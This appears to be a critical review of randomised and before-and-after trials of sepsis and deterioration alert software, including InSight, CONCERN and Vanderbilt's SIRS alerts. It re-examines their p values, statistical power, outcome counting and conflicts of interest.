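Length of hospital stay was the primary outcome, and death was a secondary one. The copy of the registry entry in trials.co's *An Algorithm Driven Sepsis Prediction Biomarker* (2016) lists the same two outcomes in the same order, so there is no sign that anyone switched them. Dascena may have registered the trial late. According to another copy of the entry, Syfrah (2017), the company submitted it on 31 December 2016, a month after the first patient joined.

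### One tail or two

A two-tailed p value counts differences in either direction, while a one-tailed p value counts only those in the direction the investigators hoped for. When the result goes that way, the one-tailed value is half as large. A one-tailed test makes sense only if the investigators would treat a harmful effect the same as no effect. That is hard to defend for a sepsis alert, because alerts can do harm.

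For hospital stay, the published standard errors are 1.23 days without InSight and 0.912 with it. The standard error of the difference is √(1.23² + 0.912²), or about 1.53 days. The difference of 2.7 days is 1.76 times that, which gives a two-sided p value of about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.7 days shorter with InSight to 0.3 days longer. HeRO's primary outcome also had a p value of 0.08, and its investigators reported that result as not significant. By the same standard, the reduction in hospital stay, the San Francisco trial's primary outcome, was not significant either.

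The evidence on deaths is a little stronger. The investigators compared the two death rates with a z-test, and doubling their p value gives about 0.04. They also tested the ratio of the two rates, and doubling that p value gives 0.05. Both tests rely on an approximation that becomes less reliable when there are few deaths, and only six patients died in the InSight group.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It takes the 22 deaths as given and asks how often chance alone would split them this unevenly between the groups. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the InSight group is:

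P(*k*) = C(67, *k*) × C(75, 22 − *k*) / C(142, 22)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients from *n*. The probabilities of six or fewer deaths in the InSight group add up to 3.4%. Splits at least as unlikely in the other direction, with 15 or more deaths, add another 2.7%. The two-sided p value is therefore about 0.06.

The result depends on very few patients, whichever test one uses. With one more death in the InSight group, the trial's own method would have given a two-sided p value of 0.07.

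### Too few patients

The investigators wanted an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 1.5 days in hospital stay. They expected about 150 patients and stopped at 142 when the study period ended. But hospital stays varied widely. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the group's size gives standard deviations of about 10.7 days without InSight and 7.5 with it. The number of patients needed in each group is then:

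(1.645 + 0.842)² × (10.7² + 7.5²) / 1.5² ≈ 470

The first number in the formula corresponds to a one-tailed test at the 0.05 level, and the second to an 80% chance of detecting the target effect. A two-tailed test would need nearly 600 patients per group. With about 70 per group, the trial had only a 25% chance of detecting that effect, even with the more lenient one-tailed test.

A small trial is likely to miss a real effect and to overestimate any effect it does find. With a standard error of 1.53 days, the observed reduction had to be at least 2.5 days to count as significant. If InSight really shortened stays by 1.5 days, any significant result would be an overestimate. Over many repetitions of the trial, the significant results would average a reduction of about 3.4 days, more than twice the true effect. If the true reduction were half a day, about one repetition in eleven would be significant,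 and those would average 3.2 days. Journals and readers favor significant results, so the overestimates get more attention.

The trial was also too small for a modest, believable reduction in deaths to be statistically significant. Even on a one-tailed test, the observed reduction had to be about 10 percentage points, nearly half the control group's death rate.

### Could the alert have saved this many people?

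Taken at face value, the trial implies that InSight prevented one death for every eight patients it monitored. The HeRO trial's estimate was one for every 48. At the control group's death rate, about 14 of the 67 InSight patients would have died, so the alert would have prevented about eight deaths in roughly two months.

The most obvious way InSight could have reduced deaths is through earlier antibiotics. Patients in the InSight group received antibiotics 2.76 hours earlier on average, and staff drew their blood cultures 2.79 hours earlier. But only 31 of the group's 67 patients received antibiotics. If all eight lives saved were among those 31, earlier treatment lowered their risk of death by about 27 percentage points, or nearly 10 points for each hour gained.

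That is a larger effect than even a well-known study of the sickest sepsis patients suggests. In that study, which the investigators cite, Kumar and colleagues found that survival in septic shock, when blood pressure stays dangerously low, fell by 7.6% for every hour without suitable antibiotics. The investigators acknowledge that other researchers dispute this figure. Only five patients in the trial had a diagnosis code for septic shock.

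The time gained, 2.76 hours, is uncertain. The comparison covers only patients who received antibiotics, 39 in the control group and 31 in the InSight group. Randomisation made the full groups comparable, but not these subsets, because an alert can change who gets antibiotics. The trial report also gives no confidence interval for the time gained.

Deaths were also lower with InSight among patients without a sepsis code, whom a sepsis alert should hardly affect. The published percentages imply that 8 of 20 patients with a sepsis code died in the control group, against 3 of 22 in the InSight group. Among patients without one, 8 of 55 died in the control group (14.5%) and 3 of 45 in the InSight group (6.7%). In the HeRO trial, by contrast, nearly all of the reduction in deaths was among infants with proven infections, as one would expect.

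Perhaps the calls drew attention to patients who were deteriorating for other reasons, or led to treatment that prevented sepsis before anyone recorded it. A simpler explanation is that the control patients happened to be sicker. Randomising only 142 patients can easily produce this imbalance, and the published comparison of the groups includes no score for severity of illness on admission.

### Sepsis codes, open groups and company staff

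In the InSight group, 24% of patients had a diagnosis code for sepsis without organ failure, compared with 12% of controls. Fewer had a code for severe sepsis or septic shock, at 9% compared with 15%. The investigators suggest that InSight detected sepsis early and kept it from getting worse.

That is possible, but hospitals assign these codes after the stay, so the calls may instead have led staff to record milder cases. If so, the reported fall in the death rate among patients with a sepsis code, from 40.0% to 13.6%, overstates the benefit.

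Once a call came, staff also knew that InSight was monitoring the patient. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Algorithm Driven Sepsis Prediction Biomarker*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as open label, meaning that group assignments weren't hidden. The investigators acknowledge that nurses may have watched patients more closely after a call, and that this attention, rather than early prediction, may have improved outcomes. If so, a simpler alert might work as well. Contamination, on the other hand, could have reduced the measured effect.

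Dascena sponsored the trial, and two of the five authors worked for the company, including its founder, Ritankar Das. Those two were responsible for the statistical analysis. The other three authors received research grants from Dascena, and one of them also took consulting fees. Two US federal agencies also provided funding. The ties to Dascena matter more for analytic choices than for the death counts. For example, the primary outcome was significant under the one-tailed test the trial used, but would not have been under the usual two-tailed test. The manufacturer was also involved in the HeRO trial, but an independent statistician did that analysis.

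### A community hospital in New Jersey

Dascena next reported results from whole hospitals. In *Reducing patient mortality, length of stay and readmissions*, McCoy and Das studied Cape Regional Medical Center, a 242-bed hospital in New Jersey, which introduced the algorithm in 2017. They compared patients from November 2016 through January 2017 with patients from three periods between February and May 2017. The death rate among "sepsis-related" patients fell from 7.37% to 2.93%, a 60% reduction. The average hospital stay fell from 3.35 to 3.03 days, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

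McCoy and Das counted adults as "sepsis-related" if they met at least two SIRS criteria at any point during the stay, so a patient with a fever and a fast pulse would qualify even without sepsis. They avoided diagnosis codes because codes are often inaccurate and because successful early treatment might prevent the diagnosis. A change in sepsis coding therefore cannot explain their result. But a change in monitoring could also change which patients are counted, because the more often staff measure a patient's vital signs, the more likely it is that two of them will be abnormal at some point.

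The number of qualifying patients rose sharply. The monthly rates below are the author's calculations from the published dates and counts.

| | Before InSight | After InSight |
|---|---|---|
| Days covered | 92 | 98 |
| Patients with two or more SIRS criteria | 407 | 921 |
| Such patients per 30 days | 133 | 282 |
| Deaths among them | 30 | 27 |
| Deaths per 30 days | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Death rate | 7.4% | 2.9% |

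Deaths per month hardly changed, and the difference is well within chance. The death rate fell mainly because the number of patients in the comparison more than doubled. If patients had kept qualifying at the earlier rate, 27 deaths in 98 days would have meant a death rate of about 6.2%, not 2.9%. It seems more likely that many of the extra patients were only mildly ill, but if they were as sick as the earlier patients, the published reduction could still be real. McCoy and Das don't explain why the number of patients rose, although they say the algorithm may have prompted staff to check the SIRS criteria more often.

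Readmissions within 30 days fell even more, from 46% of patients before the change to 8% in the final month. There is no obvious way a sepsis alert could prevent five in six readmissions, which also suggests that the two groups were not comparable.

Besides changing its software, the hospital held training sessions, set up a quality improvement team and brought the algorithm to its emergency department, which had previously had no formal sepsis screening. Staff gave the full set of recommended early sepsis care to 73% of patients afterwards, compared with 49% in 2016. Care may well have improved, but the study cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of the other changes. McCoy and Das say they cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect.

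The study provides more useful evidence about workload. The hospital started with the same alert threshold as UCSF, a score of 80, but clinicians soon reported that they had more patients to assess at the bedside than they could manage. The team adjusted the threshold to flag fewer patients and blocked repeat alerts for six hours.

### Nine hospitals

The largest reported benefits come from a study that Dascena and several hospitals published in 2020. It covers 75,147 visits to nine American hospitals between early 2017 and mid-2018. Of these visits, 17,758 counted as sepsis-related under the same two-criteria rule. Deaths fell by 39.5%, hospital stay by 32.3% and readmissions within 30 days by 22.7%.

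These figures come from wards and emergency departments, not ICUs. The patients the algorithm monitored were 45 on average, younger than most people with sepsis, so many were probably never at much risk. McCoy also co-wrote this study, and some of its patients may also appear in the New Jersey report.

In this before-and-after study, only four of the nine hospitals had collected any data before the algorithm went live. For the other five, the baseline was the first month with the alerts running. The researchers argue that using that month would hide some of the benefit, which is true if the alerts worked from the start. But one month is a very short baseline, and an unusual month would distort every later comparison.

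The researchers repeated the analysis in three hospitals that had at least a month of earlier data, and found that deaths fell by 42.5% and length of stay by 23.8%. The baseline was still small, with 971 sepsis-related patients against 10,646 afterwards. This imbalance makes it hard to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the season or other changes over the following year.

When baselines are short, an apparent improvement may also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a hospital treats 400 such patients each quarter, and on average about 20 of them (5%) die. One quarter, 28 die by chance, and the worried managers buy an alert system. The next quarter is likely to have about 20 deaths, so the hospital can report a 29% reduction even if the alerts did nothing. Neither study reports that a hospital bought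 the algorithm after a bad spell, but their baselines are too short to rule it out.

With 17,758 patients, the results as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample doesn't make the earlier and later patients alike. The analysis has other weaknesses. The researchers excluded months with fewer than five alerts, which affected three hospitals. Only six hospitals supplied data on deaths and only five on readmissions. The researchers report testing the change in length of stay, which is measured in days, with a test meant for comparing proportions. Dascena registered the study in May 2019, when the data were already complete (Syfrah 2019, a copy of the registry entry), so the registration isn't evidence that the researchers chose the outcomes in advance.

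The study also estimates annual savings of $14.5 million across the nine hospitals. It multiplies the 1.56 days saved per patient by an average daily cost of $2,271, so the estimate is no more reliable than the reported reduction in length of stay.

### The trials that never ran

Dascena planned a larger randomised trial of InSight against usual care, to run at UCSF, Cape Regional and Oroville Hospital in California from January 2020 to February 2021. According to trials.co's *RCT of Sepsis Machine Learning Algorithm* (2019), the company withdrew it before enrolling anyone, giving the reason as "Study not funded". In July 2020, midway through the planned trial period, Dascena raised $50 million. Its announcement, carried by the medical device trade magazine MPO (2020), promoted InSight's results.

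The company also withdrew two other planned trials before they started. One, listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Subpopulation-Specific Sepsis Identification Using Machine Learning*, would have tested versions of the algorithm customised for groups such as surgical or cancer patients. The other, listed in trials.co's *Gram Type Infection-Specific Sepsis Identification Using Machine Learning*, would have tested a version for particular types of bacteria.

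A much larger trial began, but it could not have settled whether the alerts save lives, because every patient would have had one of two versions of the alert system. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Sepsis Alert Notification Using Clinical Data* describes a plan to randomise about 38,000 patients between InSight and HindSight, a version that learns from doctors' past treatment decisions. The aim was to reduce false alerts. The trial started in September 2021 and was still recruiting in April 2022, according to trials.co's *Machine Learning Sepsis Alert Notification Using Clinical Data* (2019). The registry now lists its status as unknown, and no results appear to have been published.

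Some hospitals were still using InSight in January 2022, according to *Dascena aims to stand out in artificial intelligence* (Southwick, 2022). By then Andrew Pucher had replaced Das as chief executive. Pucher pointed to published studies, including research in the journal that had published the San Francisco trial, and told Southwick, "We've proven to physicians that it does work." It is unclear what happened to the product after that. By August 2025, Das had founded a different company, which provides autism therapy, according to *Virtual ABA Provider Forta Health Expands to 47 States* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025).

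## Warnings drawn from nurses' records: the CONCERN trial

InSight calculates its score mainly from a patient's vital signs. Researchers at Columbia University and Mass General Brigham developed CONCERN, which instead uses how often nurses measure those signs and what they write about the patient. They tested it in a randomised trial covering 60,893 hospital stays and reported a 36% lower risk of death.

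*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint reporting the trial's results. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in April 2025, but the trial figures below come from the preprint. They show fewer deaths that were not preceded by sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care, but they do not include the total number of hospital deaths.

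### How nurses' charting becomes a colour

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly change. The patient may look paler, seem slightly confused or need a little more oxygen than an hour ago. If a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen, the patient's blood oxygen reading can stay normal, and a doctor who looks only at that reading will see nothing wrong. A worried nurse tends to check the patient more often and add comments to the record that reveal the problem, but doctors rarely read them.

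*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model uses this behaviour. Over the past 12 hours, it counts how often nurses measured each vital sign, commented on one or wrote a note, and checks whether they did so at unusual times. It also counts the as-needed doses nurses gave and the scheduled doses they withheld, and it searches the notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain or general concern. It does not use the values of the vital signs.

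The nurse who made the record therefore learns little from the model. Rossetti and colleagues point out that this nurse already knows the patient is at risk, and that the score is meant to make the concern visible to everyone else. Any lead time, the gap between a warning and the moment staff would have recognised the problem anyway, mostly benefits the doctors.

The developers say, based on past records, that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. In those records, a red CONCERN score was about as informative about events 48 hours later as a high score on either of two standard vital-sign scales was about events 6 hours later. The 42 hours is the difference between those two times. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the lead of nearly two days as a finding of the trial, but the preprint takes it from the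 earlier work.

The developers trained the model to predict death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, ICU transfer or a call to the rapid response team, which comes to the bedside in an emergency. Worried nurses often make that call, so the model partly predicts the actions of the nurses whose records it uses.

Staff see the result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record, and the software updates it every hour. Double-clicking the icon opens a page with the reasons for the score. Like the HeRO display, the icon doesn't interrupt staff or require them to respond. A similar passive display on ordinary wards showed no benefit in a separate randomised trial.

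In the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) expected the yellow icon to help most, because staff would usually already know that a red patient was in trouble. The developers set the thresholds so that about 2% of patients would be red. For yellow, the protocol gives 10% in one place and 20–25% in another.

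Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems for In-Hospital Deterioration*, interviewed 17 clinicians at two of the trial's hospitals. Some said a yellow or red icon would prompt them to open the chart or speak to the nurse. One physician assistant said colleagues noticed the score but didn't really discuss it, because it sometimes didn't match how a patient was doing. Some clinicians wanted the system to recommend an action, which it doesn't do. Some nurses had changed their charting, or said they would, to make the score match their own view of the patient.

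### The trial and its results

The trial took place in two health systems, each with one academic and one community hospital. The investigators randomised 74 units, 37 to show the icon and 37 to continue usual care. Nine units in the icon group and 12 in the usual-care group were ICUs, and the rest were general wards. The Boston-area hospitals ran the trial from October 2020 to October 2021, and the New York hospitals over the following year.

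Adults qualified if they stayed in hospital for more than 24 hours and on a study unit for at least 12. The investigators excluded patients in hospice or palliative care and those who had a do-not-resuscitate, do-not-intubate or comfort-care order before any of the trial's events. They excluded 18,156 of 79,049 stays.

| First event in the stay | Usual care (27,869 stays) | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
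|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 265 (0.95%) | 181 (0.55%) | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,578 (5.66%) | 1,461 (4.42%) | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned ICU transfer | 377 (1.35%) | 505 (1.53%) | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 128 (0.46%) | 123 (0.37%) | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| None, discharged alive | 25,521 (91.6%) | 30,754 (93.1%) | 1.107 (1.089–1.126) |

NEJM Journal Watch calculated a number needed to treat of 250 from the two death rates. After adjustment, the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower and the risk of unplanned ICU transfer was 24.9% higher. Readmissions within 30 days were about equal.

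Death was a primary outcome from the start, unlike in the HeRO and InSight trials. The difference in deaths is far larger than chance would usually produce, if patients are treated as independent of one another. The US National Institute of Nursing Research funded the trial and no manufacturer was involved, but the people who built CONCERN also ran and analysed it.

The sepsis result is weaker. Its hazard ratio was 0.823 before adjustment, and adjusting for differences between the groups removed more than half of the apparent benefit. The definition of sepsis also required staff to order cultures and give antibiotics, so a warning that affects when they do so can change the number of recorded sepsis cases without changing the number of infections.

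### Which deaths counted

The investigators followed each patient only until the first event, so a death did not count if it came after sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to an ICU. For example, if a patient developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday, the stay counted only as a case of sepsis.

The preprint is not entirely clear about this. A note to its results table mentions only discharge as a reason to stop following a patient for death. But the text describes the 181 and 265 deaths as first events, and the five rows of the table above add up to the number of stays in each group, which is possible only if each stay has a single outcome.

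Censoring a patient means ending their follow-up before the event of interest occurs. Standard survival analysis assumes that censored patients have the same future risk as similar patients who remain under observation. That is reasonable when follow-up stops because the study ends, but not here, because someone who has just developed sepsis or gone to intensive care is much more likely to die than someone who has not.

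Suppose that without a display, ten patients die on a ward and eight more die after transfer to the ICU. With the display, staff transfer five of the ten ward patients to the ICU, but all five die there. Eighteen patients die either way, yet with first-event counting, deaths would appear to fall from ten to five.

The increase in ICU transfers makes this a real concern, but extra transfers alone cannot explain the gap in the raw counts. At the usual-care rates, the 33,024 stays with CONCERN would have produced about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. There were 181 deaths and 505 transfers, or 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had died in the ICU, there would still have been 75 fewer deaths than expected.

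The adjusted hazard ratio of 0.644 for death implies about 100 fewer deaths than expected, and the adjusted ratio of 1.249 for ICU transfer implies about 101 extra transfers. Hidden deaths among the extra transfers could account for the whole difference only if practically all of those patients died. Most patients who go to an ICU survive, so these deaths probably explain only part of the benefit.

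The death counts also exclude deaths after sepsis and cardiac arrest. About 2,090 patients in each group had one of the three other events first. If 15% of them later died, that would add more than 300 deaths to each group, more than the trial counted in either. Total mortality would then be about 1.5% with CONCERN and 2.1% with usual care, a reduction of 28% instead of the 42% in the raw rates. To cancel the benefit, about 24% of these patients would have to die in the CONCERN group, against 15% in usual care. That seems unlikely, but readers cannot check it because the preprint's tables do not give total hospital deaths.

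The trial counted far fewer deaths than expected from the hospitals' own statistics. The protocol cites an average of 37.5 deaths per 10,000 inpatient days. At that rate, the usual-care group would have had about 750 deaths instead of the 265 counted. The first-event rule accounts for some of the difference, and excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders probably accounts for much of the rest.

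That exclusion could have biased the result. Doctors often write such orders during the stay, after talking with a patient who is getting worse or with the family. If a yellow or red icon prompted more of these conversations, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group and their deaths not counted. An extra 133 orders among patients who then died, or one for every 250 stays, would produce the whole raw difference. The conversations might have been good for the patients, but they would not have saved lives. The preprint's main tables do not compare the number of orders in the two groups.

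The investigators could settle most of these doubts by publishing total deaths in each group, including patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. In the preprint, they promise to share anonymised patient data with approved researchers, but according to the copy of the registry entry at Syfrah, they will not share the data.

### Patients and doctors who moved between units

Randomising whole units limits contamination best if patients and staff stay where they are, and in a hospital they don't.

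Doctors who worked on several units may have cared for patients in both groups, seeing coloured icons for some and none for others. If seeing the icons led them to take nurses' notes more seriously, usual-care patients would have benefited too, and the measured effect would be too small. But doctors short of time might also have gone first to patients with a yellow or red icon. Usual-care patients would then have waited longer, making the measured effect too large.

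Patients also moved between units. The main analysis allowed a patient's group to change during the stay and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred. If a patient spent five days on a ward with the icon, moved to a usual-care ward and died there two days later, the analysis counted the death in the usual-care group. Any benefit or harm from the first five days would therefore appear in the wrong group.

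These moves also make the raw percentages harder to interpret. Rossetti and colleagues do not explain how they counted a stay that included both kinds of unit in the totals of 33,024 and 27,869. Since each stay appears only once, it was probably counted where it ended. Usual care had a third more ICUs and fewer wards, so more very ill patients may have ended up in that group for reasons unrelated to the icon. The adjusted hazard ratio accounts for whether a patient was in an ICU at the time, but the number needed to treat of 250 does not.

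The other adjustments were for age, sex, race, ethnicity, site and chronic illness. Usual-care patients had slightly more chronic illness. None of these variables measures how acutely ill a patient was on arrival. Randomisation should balance acute illness on average, but with only 37 units in each group, a few units with unusually mild or severe cases can still affect the result.

### Seventy-four units, not 60,893 patients

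Randomising hospital units rather than individual patients reduces a trial's effective sample size (Billot, 2024). According to the preprint, every analysis accounted for this, but the published confidence intervals hardly reflect the reduction.

If all the deaths were independent, the standard error of the log hazard ratio would be about √(1/181 + 1/265), or 0.096. The published interval implies 0.097. The intervals for sepsis and ICU transfer are also about as narrow as they would be without clustering. Perhaps patients on the same unit had no more similar outcomes than patients on different units after the model adjusted for intensive care and the other factors, or perhaps the model did not fully capture the similarity.

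This matters because the units were large, averaging about 820 stays each. By the formula 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the average number of stays per unit and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same unit, a correlation of only 0.001 would multiply the number of patients needed by 1.8 and widen the confidence intervals by about 35%. The reduction in deaths would still be statistically significant, with a hazard ratio between roughly 0.50 and 0.83, but the reduction in sepsis would not. With a correlation of 0.005, the interval for deaths would only just exclude no effect. The formula is approximate for a trial in which patients move between units, but it shows that even a very small correlation could make the results much less certain.

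### A shorter stay, by 8.6% or 11.2%

The preprint reports that CONCERN shortened hospital stays by 11.2%, but its own figures give a reduction of 8.6%. The average stay was 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours with usual care, a difference of about 15 hours. The adjusted ratio of the two averages, 0.914, also corresponds to an 8.6% reduction.

The 11.2% figure nevertheless appears in the preprint's abstract and conclusion and on Columbia DBMI's project page, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. Liu's review, *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, rounds it to 11%. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's account instead says, correctly, that the average stay fell by more than half a day.

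Even 8.6% may be too high. To compare stays, the investigators put each patient in the group where they had spent the most time. They adjusted the comparison of deaths for intensive care, but not the comparison of stays. Patients who need an ICU tend to stay longer, and 12 of the 21 ICUs were in the usual-care group.

The icon could also have changed which group a patient was counted in. If it led staff to move a very ill patient from a CONCERN ward to a usual-care ICU, and the patient spent most of the stay there, the whole stay counted as usual care. This would shorten the average stay in the CONCERN group and lengthen it in the usual-care group, even if nobody went home sooner.

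In a separate analysis that did adjust for intensive care, the rate of discharge alive was about 11% higher for patients with CONCERN. This makes a real reduction in length of stay more plausible. But the analysis included only patients with no earlier event, so it provides little evidence about the sickest patients, who use the most bed days.

### Changes to the plan

The investigators registered a different kind of study from the one they ran. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *(CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support (CDS) System*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a comparison over time in which the display was to be switched on and later off, with control units that were not necessarily similar to the units using it. The investigators say that, before the study began, they found they could randomise the units, which gave them a much stronger design.

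Other changes are harder to judge. The protocol appeared in December 2021, after the first health system had finished its year. It lists 86 units instead of 74, though that number was subject to change, and includes a final phase with the display switched off, which the preprint does not report. It excludes hospice and palliative patients but does not mention do-not-resuscitate orders. Sepsis is not among its outcomes, although it is on the registry's current list. The investigators had also planned to analyse results by unit but switched to individual patients because so many moved between units.

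The protocol also lists unplanned ICU transfers among the bad outcomes that CONCERN was meant to reduce, but they increased. In the preprint, the investigators describe this increase as a likely reason for the lower mortality, because earlier intensive care can save lives. The explanation is plausible and fits the idea that doctors acted sooner on nurses' concerns, but the investigators proposed it after the fact, and without data on deaths in the ICU they cannot show that the extra transfers helped.

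The preprint says the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a relative difference in mortality of less than 1%. This must be an error, because detecting a difference that small at the usual-care death rate would take about 16 million stays in each group. The protocol's original estimate, a relative reduction of 24%, is far more realistic.

The pandemic delayed the trial at one health system by a year. Since each site ran both groups at the same time, a wave of COVID-19 would have affected both, though perhaps not equally, because hospitals converted some ordinary units to COVID-19 care. Two of the clinicians Schwartz and colleagues interviewed worked in converted units. If more of these units were in the usual-care group, deaths in that group would have risen for reasons unrelated to the icon. The pandemic also limited staff training, which might have weakened any effect the icon had.

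### Reactions, and what is missing for ICUs

Published comment on the trial has been mostly favourable. Liu concludes that the system works and saves lives. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, calls the findings "enormous" and praises the system's display for not interrupting staff. Neither Liu's review nor the published highlights of Gleason's interview mentions that the trial left out deaths that followed another event.

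Gleason warns that charting habits differ between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. Busy nurses may take vital signs on time but record them hours later, so a model that depends on when nurses chart may work less well where they chart differently. Columbia now offers a toolkit to help other health systems install CONCERN, and their results will help show how well it works elsewhere.

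The preprint does not report outcomes separately for the 21 ICUs, so the lower death rate could come entirely from the wards. The effect may be smaller in ICUs because nurses there already check every patient often, which makes extra checks stand out less. Doctors are also usually close enough for a worried nurse to speak to them directly. The interviews by Schwartz and colleagues included no ICU clinicians because they could not recruit any.

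The trial shows that a ward display can increase transfers to intensive care. The raw counts give about 2 extra unplanned transfers per 1,000 stays, and the adjusted ratio implies about 3. Liu advises hospitals to expand ICU capacity before they introduce a system like this one.

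## Other randomised trials in adult intensive care

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, looked for every randomised trial up to November 2025 of software that supports decisions in adult ICUs. They found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. Eight improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reported lower mortality, and the review's descriptions of them match InSight and CONCERN.

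The total of 100,000 probably overstates the evidence from ICUs. If it includes all 60,893 stays in CONCERN, more than half of it comes from a trial in which 53 of the 74 units were wards. Some of the ten trials also did not test warnings, because Munoz and colleagues accepted trials of any software meant to influence decisions in real time, including programs that guide treatment.

When a trial compares many process measures, one may improve by chance, so an improvement in "at least one" is weak evidence. A count of trials also doesn't show how small an effect each one could have detected. A trial rules out a benefit of a given size only if its whole confidence interval lies below that size, and most of the trials below were too small to rule out much.

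### A sepsis alert at Vanderbilt

Hooper, Weavind and colleagues (2012), in *Randomized Trial of Automated, Electronic Monitoring to Facilitate Early Detection of Sepsis*, tested a simple rule in the medical ICU of Vanderbilt University's hospital from May to August 2009. The software looked for two or more of the four SIRS criteria within 24 hours, including an abnormal temperature or white blood cell count. The trial randomised patients when they first met the rule. In one group, the software paged the doctor and flagged the patient's name in the electronic record. The message included a question about whether the patient had sepsis but no advice on treatment. In the other group, the software recorded the time but sent no message.

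Doctors responded to 84% of the first alerts, and the median time from detection to their assessment was 54 minutes. But the alerts did not noticeably change treatment.

| Outcome | Alert sent (220 patients) | Alert withheld (222 patients) | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to a new antibiotic | 6.0 hours | 6.1 hours | 0.95 |
| Median ICU stay | 3.0 days | 3.0 days | 0.22 |
| Median hospital stay | 5.7 days | 4.7 days | 0.08 |
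| Deaths in hospital | 14% | 10% | 0.29 |

The higher death rate and longer hospital stay with the alert could easily be due to chance. Patients in the alert group were also slightly sicker at the start, with a median severity score of 18 compared with 16.

The trial found no effect on antibiotic timing, but it did not rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.8 hours earlier with the alert to 2.2 hours later, which includes the 2.76 hours gained in the San Francisco trial. Hooper and colleagues had planned to detect a gain of one hour, assuming a standard deviation of 167 minutes from a study in emergency care. Times at Vanderbilt varied far more, with the middle half of the alert group receiving their new antibiotic between 2.4 and 18.8 hours after enrolment.

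The interval for deaths, calculated from rounded percentages, runs from about 2 fewer to about 10 more per 100 patients. It excludes a fall as large as the 12 percentage points reported in San Francisco, but not a smaller, worthwhile one, such as from 10% to 9%.

### What the doctors already knew

By the time the software detected a possible case, 48% of the patients were already on antibiotics. Half of the alerts came within two hours of admission to the unit, which suggests that many patients had met the alert criteria before they arrived. Doctors were in the unit around the clock. The software could read vital signs only after a nurse had entered them in the record, so a nurse had always seen them first. Hooper and colleagues suspect that nurses caring for the sickest patients entered data later, which would have delayed alerts most for the patients who needed treatment soonest.

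Treatment already under way cannot be the whole explanation, because among the 61 patients with sepsis who were not yet on antibiotics, the median time to treatment was 3.4 hours with the alert and 3.5 hours without it. This group was small, but it had the most to gain. The doctors may already have suspected sepsis and been waiting for more information, or the alert may have helped them recognise it without making them act any sooner.

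The rule was also very unselective. Of the 560 patients admitted during the trial, 500 met it at some point. The investigators reviewed the records of the 442 patients in the trial and judged that only 180 had sepsis when the software first detected the criteria, a positive predictive value of 41%. The paper gives the specificity as 82%, but this appears to be an error, because 82% is the share of patients without sepsis who triggered the rule. By the paper's own counts, only 58 of these 320 patients did not trigger it, a specificity of 18%.

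A doctor learns little from an alert that fires for nearly nine in ten patients. Rich, Montero and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with standard sepsis alerts in ICUs, where patients generally meet at least one SIRS criterion anyway. They evaluated an alert with modified criteria, which their hospital had introduced to identify the ICU patients at greatest risk.

### Adding advice to the alert

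Hooper and colleagues suggested that an alert might work better if it came with treatment guidance. *An Electronic Tool for the Evaluation and Treatment of Sepsis* (2015) reports a trial of that idea, led by Hooper's co-author Matthew Semler, in 407 patients with sepsis in medical and surgical ICUs. The tool gathered each patient's sepsis data on one screen, assessed severity and response to treatment, displayed guidelines and let staff order the recommended care quickly.

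Both groups had sepsis alerts, so the trial tested whether the tool added anything to alerts, not whether alerts themselves help. The main outcome was the time to complete every recommended element of the first six hours of sepsis care. The hazard ratio was 1.98, where a value above 1 means faster completion with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 5.20, so the tool might have cut the completion rate by a quarter or raised it to about five times the rate without the tool.

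The interval is probably this wide because few patients completed every element. A standard approximation puts the number at about 20 of the 407. ICU mortality, days out of the ICU and days off the ventilator did not differ between the groups. If 15% of patients died, for example, the margin of error on the difference in deaths would be about 7 percentage points either way.

Staff used the tool to enter orders in only 28% of the cases where they could have, so the result is stronger evidence that ICU doctors did not want this tool than that its advice was useless.

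*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, a more recent trial outside intensive care, studied patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. Software paged staff if a patient was at risk of missing part of the care recommended for the first three hours. The share of patients who received all of this care rose from 17.1% to 22.7%, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.8).

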